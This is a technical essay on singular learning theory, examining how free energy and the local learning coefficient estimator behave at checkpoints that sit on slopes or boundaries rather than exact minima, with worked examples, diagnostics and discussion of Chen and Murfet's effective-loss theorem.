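Now replace the ball with a cube of side 2r whose edges lie along the parameter axes. The integral splits into d factors, one per parameter. Where the gradient component gᵢ is non-zero, the factor is

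∫ exp(−ngᵢu) du ≈ exp(nr|gᵢ|)/(n|gᵢ|),

with u running from −r to r. Where gᵢ is zero, the factor is just 2r. If k components are non-zero,

F = n(L(w\*) − r Σ|gᵢ|) + k log n + O(1).

If the gradient lies along one axis of the cube, the coefficient is 1 and the samples spread over a face. If every component of the gradient is non-zero, the coefficient is d and the samples gather at a corner. Rotating the cube slightly can therefore change the coefficient from 1 to d, even though the model, the data and w\* stay the same. With a million parameters, the cube gives 1 or 1,000,000 in these two cases, and the ball gives 500,000.5.

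The corner result is also known outside learning theory. *Capture-zone distribution in one-dimensional sub-monolayer film growth* (2011) uses a theorem in which a two-dimensional integral with its minimum at a corner shrinks as the inverse square of the large parameter, which matches the corner result for k = 2.

*The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2014) studies posteriors whose true parameter lies on the edge of the allowed region. It finds that the posterior's width is of order 1/n in each coordinate with a non-zero gradient and n^(−1/2) in the others. One example is a Poisson model with a true rate of zero. All n counts are then zero, and the likelihood of a rate θ is exp(−nθ). Under a flat prior, the posterior is exponential with mean 1/n, and the free energy is log n plus a constant. If the prior density is proportional to θ^(α−1), the coefficient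 of log n becomes α, so the prior's behaviour at the edge affects the leading terms. The boundary in this model occurs naturally because a rate cannot be negative, whereas the boundary around a checkpoint is an analyst's choice.

With a flat wall, the coefficient does depend on some of the model's geometry. For the loss w₁ + w₂⁴ on an aligned square, the coefficient is 1 + 1/4, where the 1/4 is the learning coefficient for the second direction. But any slope along w₂, however slight, moves the lowest point along the face to a place where the loss has ordinary curvature or to a corner, and the 1/4 then becomes 1/2 or 1.

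### A Gaussian pull

The usual estimator uses a quadratic penalty of strength γ instead of a hard boundary, and the corresponding free energy is defined at any parameter. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) uses essentially this free energy as a training objective, estimating its gradient with a short run of SGLD before each update. The parameter does not have to be at a minimum, because the method does not estimate an exponent.

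For a linear loss we can compute it exactly. Write u for w − w\*, and treat the pull as a normalised Gaussian prior with variance 1/γ in each direction. Completing the square gives

−n g·u − (γ/2)|u|² = −(γ/2)|u + ng/γ|² + n²|g|²/(2γ).

The first term on the right is the same Gaussian shifted downhill, so it integrates to the constant that normalised the prior. What remains is

F = nL(w\*) − n²|g|²/(2γ).

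There is no logarithm, and the number of parameters has dropped out. The samples keep a variance of 1/γ in each direction however large n becomes, and their centre moves downhill by n|g|/γ. The same formula follows from a result of Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Relaxation*. With t = n/γ, they show that the free energy per example obeys

∂F̄/∂t = −½|∇F̄|² + (1/(2n)) ΔF̄,

where F̄ equals L at t = 0 and Δ is the sum of second derivatives. For a linear loss the last term is zero and the gradient stays at g, so F̄ falls at the constant rate |g|²/2.

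If the Gaussian is left unnormalised, as in *Entropy-SGD*, F gains a term (d/2) log γ. Raising γ in proportion to n, to keep the samples close, then produces a log n term with coefficient d/2 that comes entirely from the Gaussian's pull.

The quadratic fall in F can't continue forever. A language model's loss is never negative, so with a normalised prior F cannot be negative either. As n grows, the samples simply leave the region where the loss is linear. Adding a curvature h to a single sloping direction shows where they go:

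F = nL(w\*) − n²g²/(2(nh + γ)) + ½ log(1 + nh/γ).

For large n this becomes n(L(w\*) − g²/(2h)) + ½ log n + O(1), the ordinary expansion around a minimum at distance g/h from w\*. The ½ log n term therefore comes from that minimum rather than from w\*. With γ fixed, the same happens on any landscape, because a Gaussian gives every parameter some weight, and for large enough n the region around the lowest-loss parameter dominates the integral wherever it is.

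### Slopes too small to matter at a given n

The theory can reasonably be defended on the grounds that all of these limits send n to infinity, while any actual calculation uses a finite n. Suppose the loss is L(w) = K(w) + g·(w − w\*), where K has a minimum at w\* with local learning coefficient λ. Inside a ball of radius r around w\*, the slope changes the exponent nL(w) by at most nr|g|, so the local free energy differs from that of K by at most the same amount. As long as this difference is small compared with λ log n, the first two terms of Watanabe's expansion remain a good description, and w\* looks like a critical point. As n grows, smaller differences in loss affect the free energy, and eventually the slope does too.

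A valley with a gentle descent makes a convenient numerical case. Let

L(w) = L(w\*) + 0.0001·w₁ + ½w₂²

on the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, with w\* at the origin and a uniform prior. Without the slope, w₁ would be an unused direction and λ would be 1/2. Here r = 1, the distance from the origin to the downhill wall.

| n | nr\|g\| | λ log n | F − nL(w\*), no slope | F − nL(w\*), with slope |
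|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.38 | 4.22 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5.8 | 5.53 | −1.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 6.9 | 6.68 | −88.02 |

Up to about n = 10,000, the valley floor behaves like a minimum with a log n coefficient of 1/2. The quantities nr|g| and λ log n are equal near n = 54,500, but by then the average w₁ is already 82% of the way to the downhill wall. Comparing nr|g| with 1 is therefore a safer test. At larger n, the free energy approaches n(L(w\*) − 0.0001) + (3/2) log n, because the wall adds 1 to the coefficient of log n.

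The defence also requires n to be large enough that the samples' spread in the curved direction is smaller than the neighbourhood's width. At smaller n, K's own logarithmic term has not yet appeared. For curvature h, n must be well above 1/(hr²), so w\* looks critical when n is roughly between 1/(hr²) and 1/(r|g|). In the example, this range is from 1 to 10,000. Shrinking the square to r = 0.01 moves the range to between 10,000 and 1,000,000, and at r = 0.0001 the two ends meet, leaving no range of n in which w\* looks critical.

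Singular directions make the window narrower. If ½w₂² becomes w₂⁴, the lower end is 1/r⁴. At r = 0.1 the window then runs from n = 10,000 to n = 100,000, but at r = 0.01 there is no window, because the lower end (100 million) is above the upper end (one million). A checkpoint must therefore be closest to critical for the singular directions, which are the ones that separate singular learning theory from classical statistics. Many curved directions also raise the lower end, because the typical distance of the samples from the centre grows as the square root of the number of curved directions. With a billion such directions, h = 1 and r = 1, n would need to be well above a billion.

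*Quantitative low-temperature spectral asymptotics for reversible diffusions in temperature-dependent domains* (2025) treats such crossovers rigorously for ordinary minima. It extends Laplace's method to regions that change with the large parameter, including regions that come close to the minimum without containing it. The theorem assumes positive curvature in every direction at the minimum, so it does not cover singular minima.

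Sampling noise complicates the defence further. The calculation above used the population loss, but with n examples the measured slope along w₁ is g plus random noise of about √(c/n), where c is the variance of the single-example gradient in that direction. This noise changes the exponent by up to about r√(cn). Watanabe's conditions prevent this at an exact minimum, because moving along a truly flat direction changes no prediction and c is therefore zero. Moving along a sloping valley does change predictions, so the noise can affect the exponent even when g is too small to matter. For the row with n = 10,000 to hold for the empirical loss, c would have to be well below 0.002.

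Whether the slopes left by ordinary training are small enough is an empirical question, and results from a cruder approximation are discouraging. That method estimates minus the free energy by assuming a quadratic minimum at the trained weights. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) found that the estimate deteriorates severely when training stops before convergence. On toy data, the method gave a network with 2,600 parameters error bars wider than the overall spread of the values it was predicting. Expanding around the minimum of a linearised version of the network fixed this. The quadratic method is more rigid than sampling, so its failure doesn't show that LLC estimates fail too. But *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which computes LLC estimates throughout training, acknowledges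 that its checkpoints will typically not be local minima, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the slope by measuring volume with a cost other than the training loss.

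## What the learning-coefficient estimator measures away from a minimum

A checkpoint from an unfinished run has no local learning coefficient, but the sampler still returns an estimate of one. If the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint, we can calculate this estimate exactly. It depends on both the curvature and the slope at the checkpoint, and a nonzero slope always lowers it.

### The estimate for a quadratic loss

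Let u be the displacement from the checkpoint w\*, measured along the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives. Direction i then has a slope gᵢ and a curvature hᵢ, and

L(w) = L(w\*) + Σ (gᵢuᵢ + ½hᵢuᵢ²).

Write t for the sampling scale nβ, and use the population loss in place of the empirical loss. The sampler's density is then a product of one factor per direction,

exp(−t gᵢuᵢ − ½(γ + t hᵢ)uᵢ²),

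which is a Gaussian with mean −t gᵢ/(γ + t hᵢ) and variance 1/(γ + t hᵢ). The average of uᵢ² is the variance plus the square of the mean. Substituting both averages into the loss and multiplying the rise by t gives

LLC estimate = Σ ½ t hᵢ/(γ + t hᵢ) − Σ t²gᵢ²(γ + t hᵢ/2)/(γ + t hᵢ)².

The first sum adds up the earlier one-direction result over all directions, which gives a soft count of the directions with curvature above about γ/t. Ji and colleagues derive the same sum for a loss with zero gradient. The second sum is the effect of the slope, which moves the centre of the samples downhill from w\* to a point with lower loss.

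For example, take a single direction with h = 1 and a checkpoint 0.1 away from the minimum. The slope is then 0.1, the checkpoint's loss is 0.005 above the minimum, and the minimum's learning coefficient is 1/2. With γ = 100, the formula gives these values:

| t | Count term | Gradient term | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | −0.009 | 0.037 |
| 21.7 | 0.089 | −0.035 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.250 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
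| 1,000 | 0.455 | −4.959 | −4.504 |
| 324,150 | 0.500 | −1,620.8 | −1,620.3 |

The estimate becomes negative near t = 62. At large t the samples settle around the true minimum, and the estimate approaches 1/2 minus t times the checkpoint's excess loss of 0.005. Lau and colleagues warn that negative estimates can occur when w\* is not near a local minimum. The user can see from a negative estimate that something is wrong, but the estimate at t = 21.7 is positive and still only about a ninth of the true coefficient. The pull hides most of the curvature, and the slope removes 40% of what remains.

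In this example, strengthening the pull by raising γ does not turn a negative estimate positive. Both the gradient term and the count term shrink, but the gradient term stays between tg²/h and 2tg²/h times the size of the count term, and the ratio rises towards the upper limit as γ grows.

Raising γ can suppress the slope's effect without losing the steep directions when the slope and the curvature lie in different directions, as in the river-valley picture of pretraining. Suppose 1,000 directions have curvature 100 and no slope, and one flat direction has a slope of 0.1. At t = 1,000 and γ = 100, the steep directions add 499.5 to the estimate and the flat one subtracts 100. Raising γ to 1,000 reduces the subtraction to 10, while the steep directions still add 495.

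The formula also requires γ + t hᵢ to be positive in every direction, which can fail where the loss curves downward. With h = −1, γ = 100 and no slope, the estimate is −0.06 at t = 10 and −4.5 at t = 90. From t = 100, the pull is too weak to hold the samples near the checkpoint, and the quadratic calculation gives no finite answer. In a real network, higher-order terms in the loss eventually stop the samples, possibly far from the checkpoint.

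### Why a small sampling scale gives stable estimates

The standard recommendation is t = n/log n, which is about 324,000 for a training run on five million sequences (the last row of the table). *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) instead used t = m/log m, where m is the number of examples in each SGLD batch. For its language models m was 100, so t was about 21.7.

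Their reason was computational. Each update multiplies the loss gradient by t, so a larger t requires smaller steps to keep the sampler stable. The gradient then outweighs the injected noise, and the user needs larger batches and longer chains to compensate.

The smaller t also reduces the effect of the slope because, while the pull dominates, the gradient term grows in proportion to t² and the count term only in proportion to t. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient term is about 3,200 times the count term at t = 324,150 but only 0.4 times the count term at t = 21.7.

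Across a whole network, the slopes lower the estimate by at most t²|g|²/γ if no direction curves downward. Here |g| is the length of the gradient, and the limit is 4.7|g|² at t = 21.7 and γ = 100. Even if the OPEN-1B run's median minibatch gradient norm of 0.128 came entirely from the slope, it would lower the estimate by less than 0.1. This is only an indication, because OPEN-1B is a different model with a different parameter scale, but it suggests that the slope at a typical pretraining checkpoint has a negligible effect on the estimate at these settings.

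Hoogland and colleagues find it "quite surprising" that the procedure works far from a local minimum, since the samples should drift towards lower loss. They still obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They leave the explanation open, but suggest that the checkpoint may be a critical point of some other loss. The small t may be enough to explain the stability. If no direction curves downward, the samples drift downhill by at most t|g|/γ, or 0.22|g|.

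A small t keeps the estimator stable by hiding the slope, but it also hides the degenerate directions that singular learning theory is about. For example, the learning coefficient at an exact minimum of the loss w⁴ is 1/4. With γ = 100 and t = 21.7, the pull alone sets the width of the samples, so the average of w⁴ is about 3/γ² = 0.0003 and the estimate is 0.0065. At t = 324,150, the estimate is about 0.235. To recover the 1/4, t must be much larger than γ², which is 10,000 here. At a checkpoint with a slope, a t that large also exposes the slope, and the gradient term can dominate.

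At t = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above 4.6. The estimate is a valid measurement of the loss surface, but not the exponent in Watanabe's theorem.

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC estimate to find four stage boundaries in the training of a small transformer on linear regression. Two more familiar measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix, missed three of them. This is evidence that the estimate contains information those measures lack. It is weaker evidence that the information comes from degeneracy, because a soft count of directions can also diverge from the trace on an exactly quadratic loss. Each direction adds at most 1/2 to the count, whereas a few very steep directions can dominate the trace.

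The count also has no natural threshold, at least in the one language model where researchers have examined it closely. Ji and colleagues computed the curvature spectrum of all 144 components (attention heads and MLP blocks) of Pythia-1B. They measured the loss as the change from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes the gradient zero there. With weights measured in units of their typical size, the soft count grew roughly as (t/γ)^0.6 between t/γ = 10,000 and t/γ = 1,000,000, or about 16-fold over that range. The spectrum has no gap between curved and flat directions where the count could level off. The absolute value of an estimate therefore depends heavily on the chosen γ and t, even where the gradient is zero.

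The same measurements put an upper bound on the contribution of the higher-order terms. Among draws that preserved the model's predictions, the quartic correction typically changed the count by 0.03% at t/γ = 10,000. When Ji and colleagues let the weights of one MLP block vary by about 0.4 times their typical size, the sampled estimate exceeded the quadratic one by up to 44%, but some of those draws changed the predictions.

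### Tests where the answer is known

To test the estimator on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues drew random architectures with up to 40 hidden layers, gave them random weights, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices. They generated training data from each network. In one set of experiments the sampler started at the true weights, and in the other at weights that SGD had found in 50,000 steps. The estimates agreed closely with theory in both sets.

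Only the second set tests a centre that may not be an exact minimum. For the larger networks n was one million, so t was about 72,000. With t that large, 0.001 of excess loss that the samples could recover would lower the estimate by about 72. The agreement therefore implies that SGD had left so little excess loss that its effect on the estimate was small relative to the coefficient. That is plausible for these networks, but a language model midway through pretraining still has much more loss to remove.

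In the largest of these tests, the samples stayed local because the chains were short, not because of the pull. With γ = 1 and a step size ε of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the pull needs about 2/(εγ) steps, or 100 million, to act on a flat direction, and each chain had 50,000. In that time the noise moves an unconstrained weight by about 0.03, compared with a spread of 1 if the chain ran long enough for the pull to limit it. In the language-model chains of Hoogland and colleagues, the pull did have time to act. With γ = 100 and ε = 0.001, it needed only about 20 of the 200 steps.

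*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks, using 100 random problems in each of four size classes up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD gave accurate averages only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs also diverged. Two variants that set each weight's step size from the recent size of its gradients were accurate over a wider range. They also ranked networks more reliably by their true learning coefficients, which matters for studies that track changes over training. Hitchcock and Hoogland favour the RMSProp-based variant, partly because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size it returns absurdly large values, whereas the Adam-based one degrades gradually. Every chain started at the true parameters, which are a minimum, so the benchmark did not test how a slope affects the samplers.

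No theorem guarantees these successes. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the origin, typically linear growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever M is at least two. The full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges under such growth. It is an open problem why short local runs still give accurate answers.

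Even a chain started at a true minimum can escape into a neighbouring basin. We can calculate the consequences for a small autoencoder that *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analysed exactly. The autoencoder compresses six features into two dimensions. In one solution, the weight vectors of five features form a regular pentagon, with a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient of 7. In another, all six form a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and a learning coefficient of 8.5.

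Suppose a chain starts at the pentagon with t = 1,000 and crosses into the hexagon's basin. The average loss there is about 0.0482 + 8.5/1,000, which is below the loss at the starting point, so the estimate is about −12. If only a tenth of the recorded samples come from the hexagon's basin, the estimate is 5.1. That value would be plausible for a slightly more degenerate solution, but it is not the coefficient of either the pentagon or the hexagon. Hoogland and colleagues list such escapes as a failure mode of the sampler and attribute them to a pull that is too weak.

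Chen and colleagues also tracked the estimate during SGD training, and it rose in steps as the loss fell. Unlike most language-model pretraining, training in this model pauses on plateaus near critical points, so many checkpoints nearly meet the estimator's assumptions.

### How far the samples move in a language model

Ji and colleagues measured how far the samples travel in Pythia-1B on the task of predicting closing brackets in strings of nested brackets. At each of four checkpoints, from initialization to the end of training, they sampled either all the weights or only those of one of five components, which gave 24 combinations. For each combination, they ran two chains of 160 steps with γ = 100 and t = n/log n = 636, where n = 5,475 is the number of positions they scored.

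The median displacement of a weight was 3.0 times the root-mean-square size of the weights at the smaller step size, and 6.9 times at one ten times larger. None of the 48 chains, at either step size, ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly unchanged.

The sampler's noise can explain these distances without any contribution from the loss. With only the noise and the pull, each weight's variance after s steps is (1/γ)(1 − exp(−εγs)). This gives standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.089 at the two step sizes, and their ratio of 2.3 matches the measured ratio. In much longer chains the standard deviation would approach 0.1, nearly eight times the typical weight. The pull can therefore be very weak for a model with small weights, even when γ seems large.

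The loss meanwhile fell below its starting value. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 combinations, with a median of −172 at the smaller step size. Raising t to 1,700 brought the median to −544, a slightly more than proportional change, which is consistent with a gradient term that grows faster than t but more slowly than t². Ji and colleagues explain that the loss gradient was fine-tuning the model on the bracket strings. But Pythia was trained on ordinary text, so its loss is probably much steeper on the bracket task than on its pretraining data. The negative estimates therefore probably exaggerate the problem for studies that use the pretraining loss. The large displacements do apply to those studies, because the displacements come from the noise and the size of the weights.

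To keep the weights within 0.05 of their typical size, γ would need to be about 700,000. At t = 636, a direction would need a curvature above roughly 1,100 to count. Ji and colleagues conclude that a chain with such a large γ samples only the prior, the Gaussian created by the pull. The estimate is then roughly t/(2γ) times the trace of the curvature matrix, minus t²|g|²/γ, and no longer counts directions.

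Raising t along with γ would restore the count of directions but strengthen the effect of the slope. If t = γ, a slope g in a flat direction subtracts γg² from the estimate. A slope of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 at γ = 100 and 70 at γ = 700,000. To keep the samples close and still count the same directions, the checkpoint must therefore be much nearer to a critical point.

A very small t combined with a weak pull causes a different failure, in which the sampler essentially destroys the model. Ji and colleagues also ran a larger sweep over all 154 public checkpoints, with t = 1.77 and γ at most 0.1. At the final checkpoint, sampling all the weights raised the bracket loss from 1.38 to 10.56. Noise alone, with the loss gradient switched off, raised it to 11.59.

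If this happens at every checkpoint and the loss always ends near the same value C, the estimate is t(C − L(w\*)), which rises over training only because L(w\*) falls. In this sweep, the whole-model estimate and the negative of the checkpoint's loss had a correlation of about 0.99. The formula with a constant C explained 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimate for the two versions of the task, but only 18% and 49% from step 2,000 onwards, so the later estimates depended on something besides the loss. A rising estimate that mirrors a falling loss is weak evidence of growing complexity unless the samples stayed close to the checkpoint.

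### Checking an estimate

The first thing to plot is the loss along each chain, which should rise from its starting value and then level off. A fall below the starting value suggests that the chain started on a slope or escaped its starting region, and a continuing rise means that the chain is too short. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward trend can mean the estimate is significantly too low, and recommend discarding samples drawn before the loss levels off. In the Pythia sweep, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps in about 90% of cases. Averaging over only those steps, instead of the whole chain, nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking of the components.

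The dot product of gradients from two independent batches is an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient norm |g|², whereas noise biases the squared norm of a single minibatch gradient upward. If t²|g|²/γ is much smaller than the LLC estimate and there is no strongly negative curvature, the gradient term is negligible in the quadratic approximation. If the two are similar in size, the LLC estimate depends on both the local geometry and how far training still has to go.

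Repeating the estimate at several values of t, with γ fixed, shows which part of the formula dominates. If doubling t doubles the estimate, the pull dominates and the result is a rescaled trace. If the estimate falls as t grows, the cause is probably a slope, downward curvature or an escape. A true learning coefficient would give nearly the same estimate over a range of t. A positive, stable estimate at a single small t is much weaker evidence, because the count term always dominates at small enough t if the curvatures sum to a positive number.

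The user should also record how far the weights moved relative to their size and how much the predictions changed. As a control, Ji and colleagues reran the chain with the same noise but no loss gradient. If the loss rises about as much in the control, the estimate mainly measures the model's response to random noise.

Lau and colleagues check the step size with a diagnostic borrowed from a related sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step. They recommend an average acceptance probability between 0.90 and 0.95, and a lower value indicates numerical error. They advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler runs into problems, well below the 100 that both they and Hoogland and colleagues used for language models. A user who raises γ or shortens the chain until the estimate turns positive removes the warning that a negative estimate gives, but still doesn't know whether the checkpoint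 was near a minimum.

In their experiments with image classifiers, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and divergent chains by hand, and say that these were rare. A study of unfinished training should also report these failed runs, because removing them could remove the checkpoints with the largest slopes. Hoogland and colleagues reuse the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint. This makes changes easier to see, but it also gives neighbouring estimates similar errors, so a smooth curve is not strong evidence that the estimates are accurate.

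Deep linear networks would allow a more direct test of the estimator away from a minimum. One could start the chains at a chosen distance from a known minimum, then compare the estimates with the quadratic formula and the exact coefficient.

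## Whether a checkpoint minimizes some other loss

Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates away from minima. The small sampling scale may be enough to explain this, but they also conjecture that the estimator returns the LLC of some other function, one that has a critical point at the checkpoint. If that critical point is also a local minimum, the estimate would be of a true learning coefficient, though not that of the population loss.

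Taken literally, the conjecture holds at every checkpoint. If the population loss L has gradient g at the checkpoint w\*, the function L(w) − g·(w − w\*) has zero gradient there. In the quadratic approximation, its estimate differs from the estimate for L only by the gradient term, which is small at the usual settings. But this function need not be the loss for any distribution of text, and the conjecture is informative only if the other loss has a meaning of its own. One candidate uses a simplified version of the text distribution, and another uses the checkpoint's own predictions.

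### Splitting text into modes

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, simplify the distribution of text by discarding its weakest patterns. They fix the lengths of a context x and a continuation y, and arrange the true probabilities q(y|x) that y follows x in a matrix with one column per context and one row per continuation. Their method amounts to multiplying each column by √q(x), so that common contexts count for more, and taking the singular value decomposition of the result. The decomposition expresses the weighted matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over continuations, and its singular value measures its strength.

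Consider a language in which the words "red" and "blue" are equally common. After "red", the next word is "car" with probability 0.6 and "bus" with probability 0.4, and after "blue" the probabilities are reversed. The decomposition has two modes. The first, with singular value 0.71, gives "car" and "bus" a probability of 0.5 each after either colour. The second, with singular value 0.14, adds 0.1 to the probabilities of "car" after "red" and "bus" after "blue", and subtracts 0.1 from the other two. Dropping the second mode leaves a language in which the colour does not help predict the vehicle.

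Rare patterns have small singular values. If a context x always leads to y, and y follows nothing else, the pair forms a mode with singular value √q(x). A pair that accounts for one context in 10,000 therefore has a singular value of 0.01. If several contexts always lead to y, and y never follows any other context, it follows from the definitions that the singular value is the square root of y's probability. The published lemma includes an extra factor for the number of contexts, which could make the singular value exceed one, the maximum under this weighting.

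Chen and Murfet also computed modes from the Pile, a large text collection. One mode pairs the next token "to" with contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". Another pairs a closing bracket with contexts such as an opening bracket followed by "ii" or "v". The calculation left out the weighting by √q(x), so the first mode's singular value of 46 reflects roughly 2,100 contexts that nearly always precede "to", regardless of how often each one occurs. The examples therefore do not show which modes a cutoff would keep in the weighted version.

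Chen and Murfet order the modes by singular value and keep those above a threshold. Adding up the kept modes can produce negative probabilities, so they choose, from all valid conditional distributions built from those modes, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the data follow another. They call the result the effective distribution, and the loss measured against it can be called the effective loss.

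### When two losses give nearly the same estimate

The main result, Theorem 7.4, compares two SGLD chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same injected noise. One follows the gradient of the ordinary loss and the other follows the gradient of the effective loss. The theorem uses four constants, which must hold throughout a region containing both chains:

- The gradients of the two population losses differ by less than A. Chen and Murfet call this gradient-insensitivity.
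- The two population losses themselves differ by less than B, which they call log-probability-insensitivity.
- The batch gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, so M limits the curvature.
- The empirical loss changes by at most Q per unit of distance.

Write t for the sampling scale nβ, and suppose the step size ε is constant. If tM lies between γ − 2/ε and γ, then for large enough batches and datasets the two LLC estimates differ by less than

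tQA/(γ/t − M) + 2tB,

apart from corrections that can be made arbitrarily small.

The proof bounds the distance between the chains. At each step, their gradients differ by at most A plus M times the current distance, which can push the chains apart. The pull towards the checkpoint brings them back together at a rate proportional to γ, so the distance never exceeds tA/(γ − tM). Multiplying this bound by Q bounds the difference in loss, and multiplying the result by t bounds the difference between estimates. The term 2tB covers the change from one loss to the other, once at the samples and once at the checkpoint.

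Chen and Murfet used t = 10, γ = 300 and chains of 100 steps for experiments on Pythia-6.9B. They took Q = 10 as a reasonable limit because the gradient norms in a training run of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters stayed below 10 except for rare spikes. The bound is 10A + 20B at M = 20, 20A + 20B at M = 25 and 100A + 20B at M = 29. The theorem no longer applies once M reaches 30.

The requirement that M be below 30 may be hard to meet. The closest measurement Chen and Murfet found was for a small image classifier, a ResNet with 270,000 parameters. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue, which measures the steepest curvature of the loss, was about 150 at the end of training. They had no estimate for a large transformer. They suggest halving t and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M to 120, still below the ResNet's value.

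A better proof could probably relax this condition. The existing proof assumes that curvature of either sign drives the chains apart, but upward curvature brings them together when the steps are small. A limit on downward curvature alone should be enough, and the ResNet's eigenvalue of 150 measures upward curvature.

Under the theorem's actual condition, however, the estimate cannot be close to a count of curved directions. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature h contributes ½th/(γ + th). The condition keeps tM below γ, so the pull outweighs the loss in every direction, and even the steepest direction contributes less than 1/4, which is half of the full value. At M = 20 and the Pythia settings, no direction can contribute more than 0.2.

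Another difficulty is that all four constants must hold far from the checkpoint. In 100 steps, noise alone moves each sampled weight by about 0.03 or 0.06, depending on which of Chen and Murfet's two step sizes is used. If the weights are similar in size to those of Pythia-1B, that is roughly two to four times a typical weight. Gradient norms recorded along a training run provide little information about Q at that distance.

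### Why A and B might be small

A may be small because the network cannot yet learn the patterns that the cut removes. Networks have limited capacity to memorize rare pairs of tokens, and learners often pick up coarse distinctions before fine ones. The weakest modes may then have almost no effect on the gradient.

The argument for a small B is more tentative, and Chen and Murfet present it as a plausibility argument. They treat every discarded mode as a one-to-one pair like those described above. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens and at least one bit of information per token, this suggests that the discarded modes matter little for next-token prediction when contexts are longer than 33 tokens. They leave better bounds on A and B for modern transformers to future work. The theorem also requires large batches, which they acknowledge is a weakness because SGLD normally uses small ones.

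The theorem bounds the difference between the estimates for the ordinary and effective losses, but one estimate can still be several times the other, as the colour language shows. Suppose a model has one parameter w, which is the log-odds of "car" after "red" and of "bus" after "blue". The gradients of the two losses differ by 0.1 at every w. At w = 0, the model ignores the colour and exactly minimizes the effective loss, while the ordinary loss has a slope of 0.1. With t = 10 and γ = 300, the estimate is 0.0041 for the effective loss and 0.0008 for the ordinary one. The first is five times the second, even though their difference is far below the theorem's bound, which is about 0.6 if the chains stay within 0.3 of zero. In a large network, many curved directions can make the total estimate large enough that such differences don't matter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

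Much of the bound in this example comes from the B term. An LLC estimate depends only on how much the loss rises from the checkpoint, so a constant difference between the two losses would cancel, but it enters the theorem's bound twice. A bound based on how the difference changes across the region could be tighter.

### Whether the checkpoint minimizes the effective loss

Even if the two estimates are nearly equal, the checkpoint need not minimize either loss. Suppose the cut removes a single mode with a singular value close to zero, and the model's log-probabilities and their gradients stay moderate. Then A and B are close to zero at every parameter in the region, so the two estimates are nearly equal even at random weights, where neither loss has a minimum.

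Chen and Murfet acknowledge that they do not completely resolve the question. They argue only that, if the effective distribution contains the patterns the model has learned, a checkpoint is more likely to minimize the effective loss than the population loss. This is reasonable, but the conjecture needs a cut that removes everything the model has yet to learn and barely affects the estimate. These requirements conflict, since the first favours cutting many modes and the second favours cutting few.

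The size of the gradient gives a simple check. If the checkpoint is a critical point of the effective loss, all of the gradient g of the population loss comes from the discarded modes, so A must be larger than |g|. In the Pythia example with M = 20, the first part of the bound is then more than 10|g|. For a gradient norm of 0.1, this lower limit is only about one, so a small remaining gradient is compatible with the conjecture. The check does not show whether the checkpoint is a critical point of the effective loss.

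A cut also keeps or removes each mode in full, whereas gradient descent learns modes gradually. At w = 0.2 in the colour language, the model predicts "car" after "red" with probability 0.55. The ordinary loss is lowest at 0.6 and the effective loss at 0.5, so the model minimizes neither, and the two losses have slopes of equal size at 0.55. A real checkpoint probably contains many partly learned patterns. The conjecture fits best if the model learns groups of modes one at a time and pauses in between, as small models sometimes do.

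Changing the distribution can also change the learning coefficient. *Patterning* uses this effect by reweighting training data to raise the LLC of an unwanted solution. If the log-odds in the colour language were w³ instead of w, the effective loss would have a learning coefficient of 1/6 at its minimum, while the ordinary loss would have a coefficient of 1/2 at its own minimum. Two losses with different true coefficients can therefore give similar estimates at finite settings.

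One could test the conjecture directly in a language simple enough for its effective distribution to be computed, by drawing text from that distribution and continuing training from the checkpoint with small steps. If the checkpoint minimizes the effective loss, that loss should not fall.

### Inverse temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet interpret the inverse temperature β as controlling how much detail of the text distribution the estimate includes. In their bound, β appears only through the sampling scale t. With M = 20 and γ = 300, lowering t from 10 to 5 reduces the bound from 10A + 20B to 1.25A + 10B. The same tolerance then allows larger A and B, so one can cut more modes. Raising t to 14 gives 98A + 28B, which requires keeping more modes. The theorem no longer applies at t = 15.

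Hoogland and colleagues offer a related interpretation, in which β changes the effective size of the dataset. β = 2 would correspond to updating on every example twice. If the loss is an average over tokens, t = 10 gives the loss the weight of ten token predictions. A pattern that occurs once in 1,000 tokens would appear 0.01 times on average in ten tokens, so it could hardly affect the sampled distribution.

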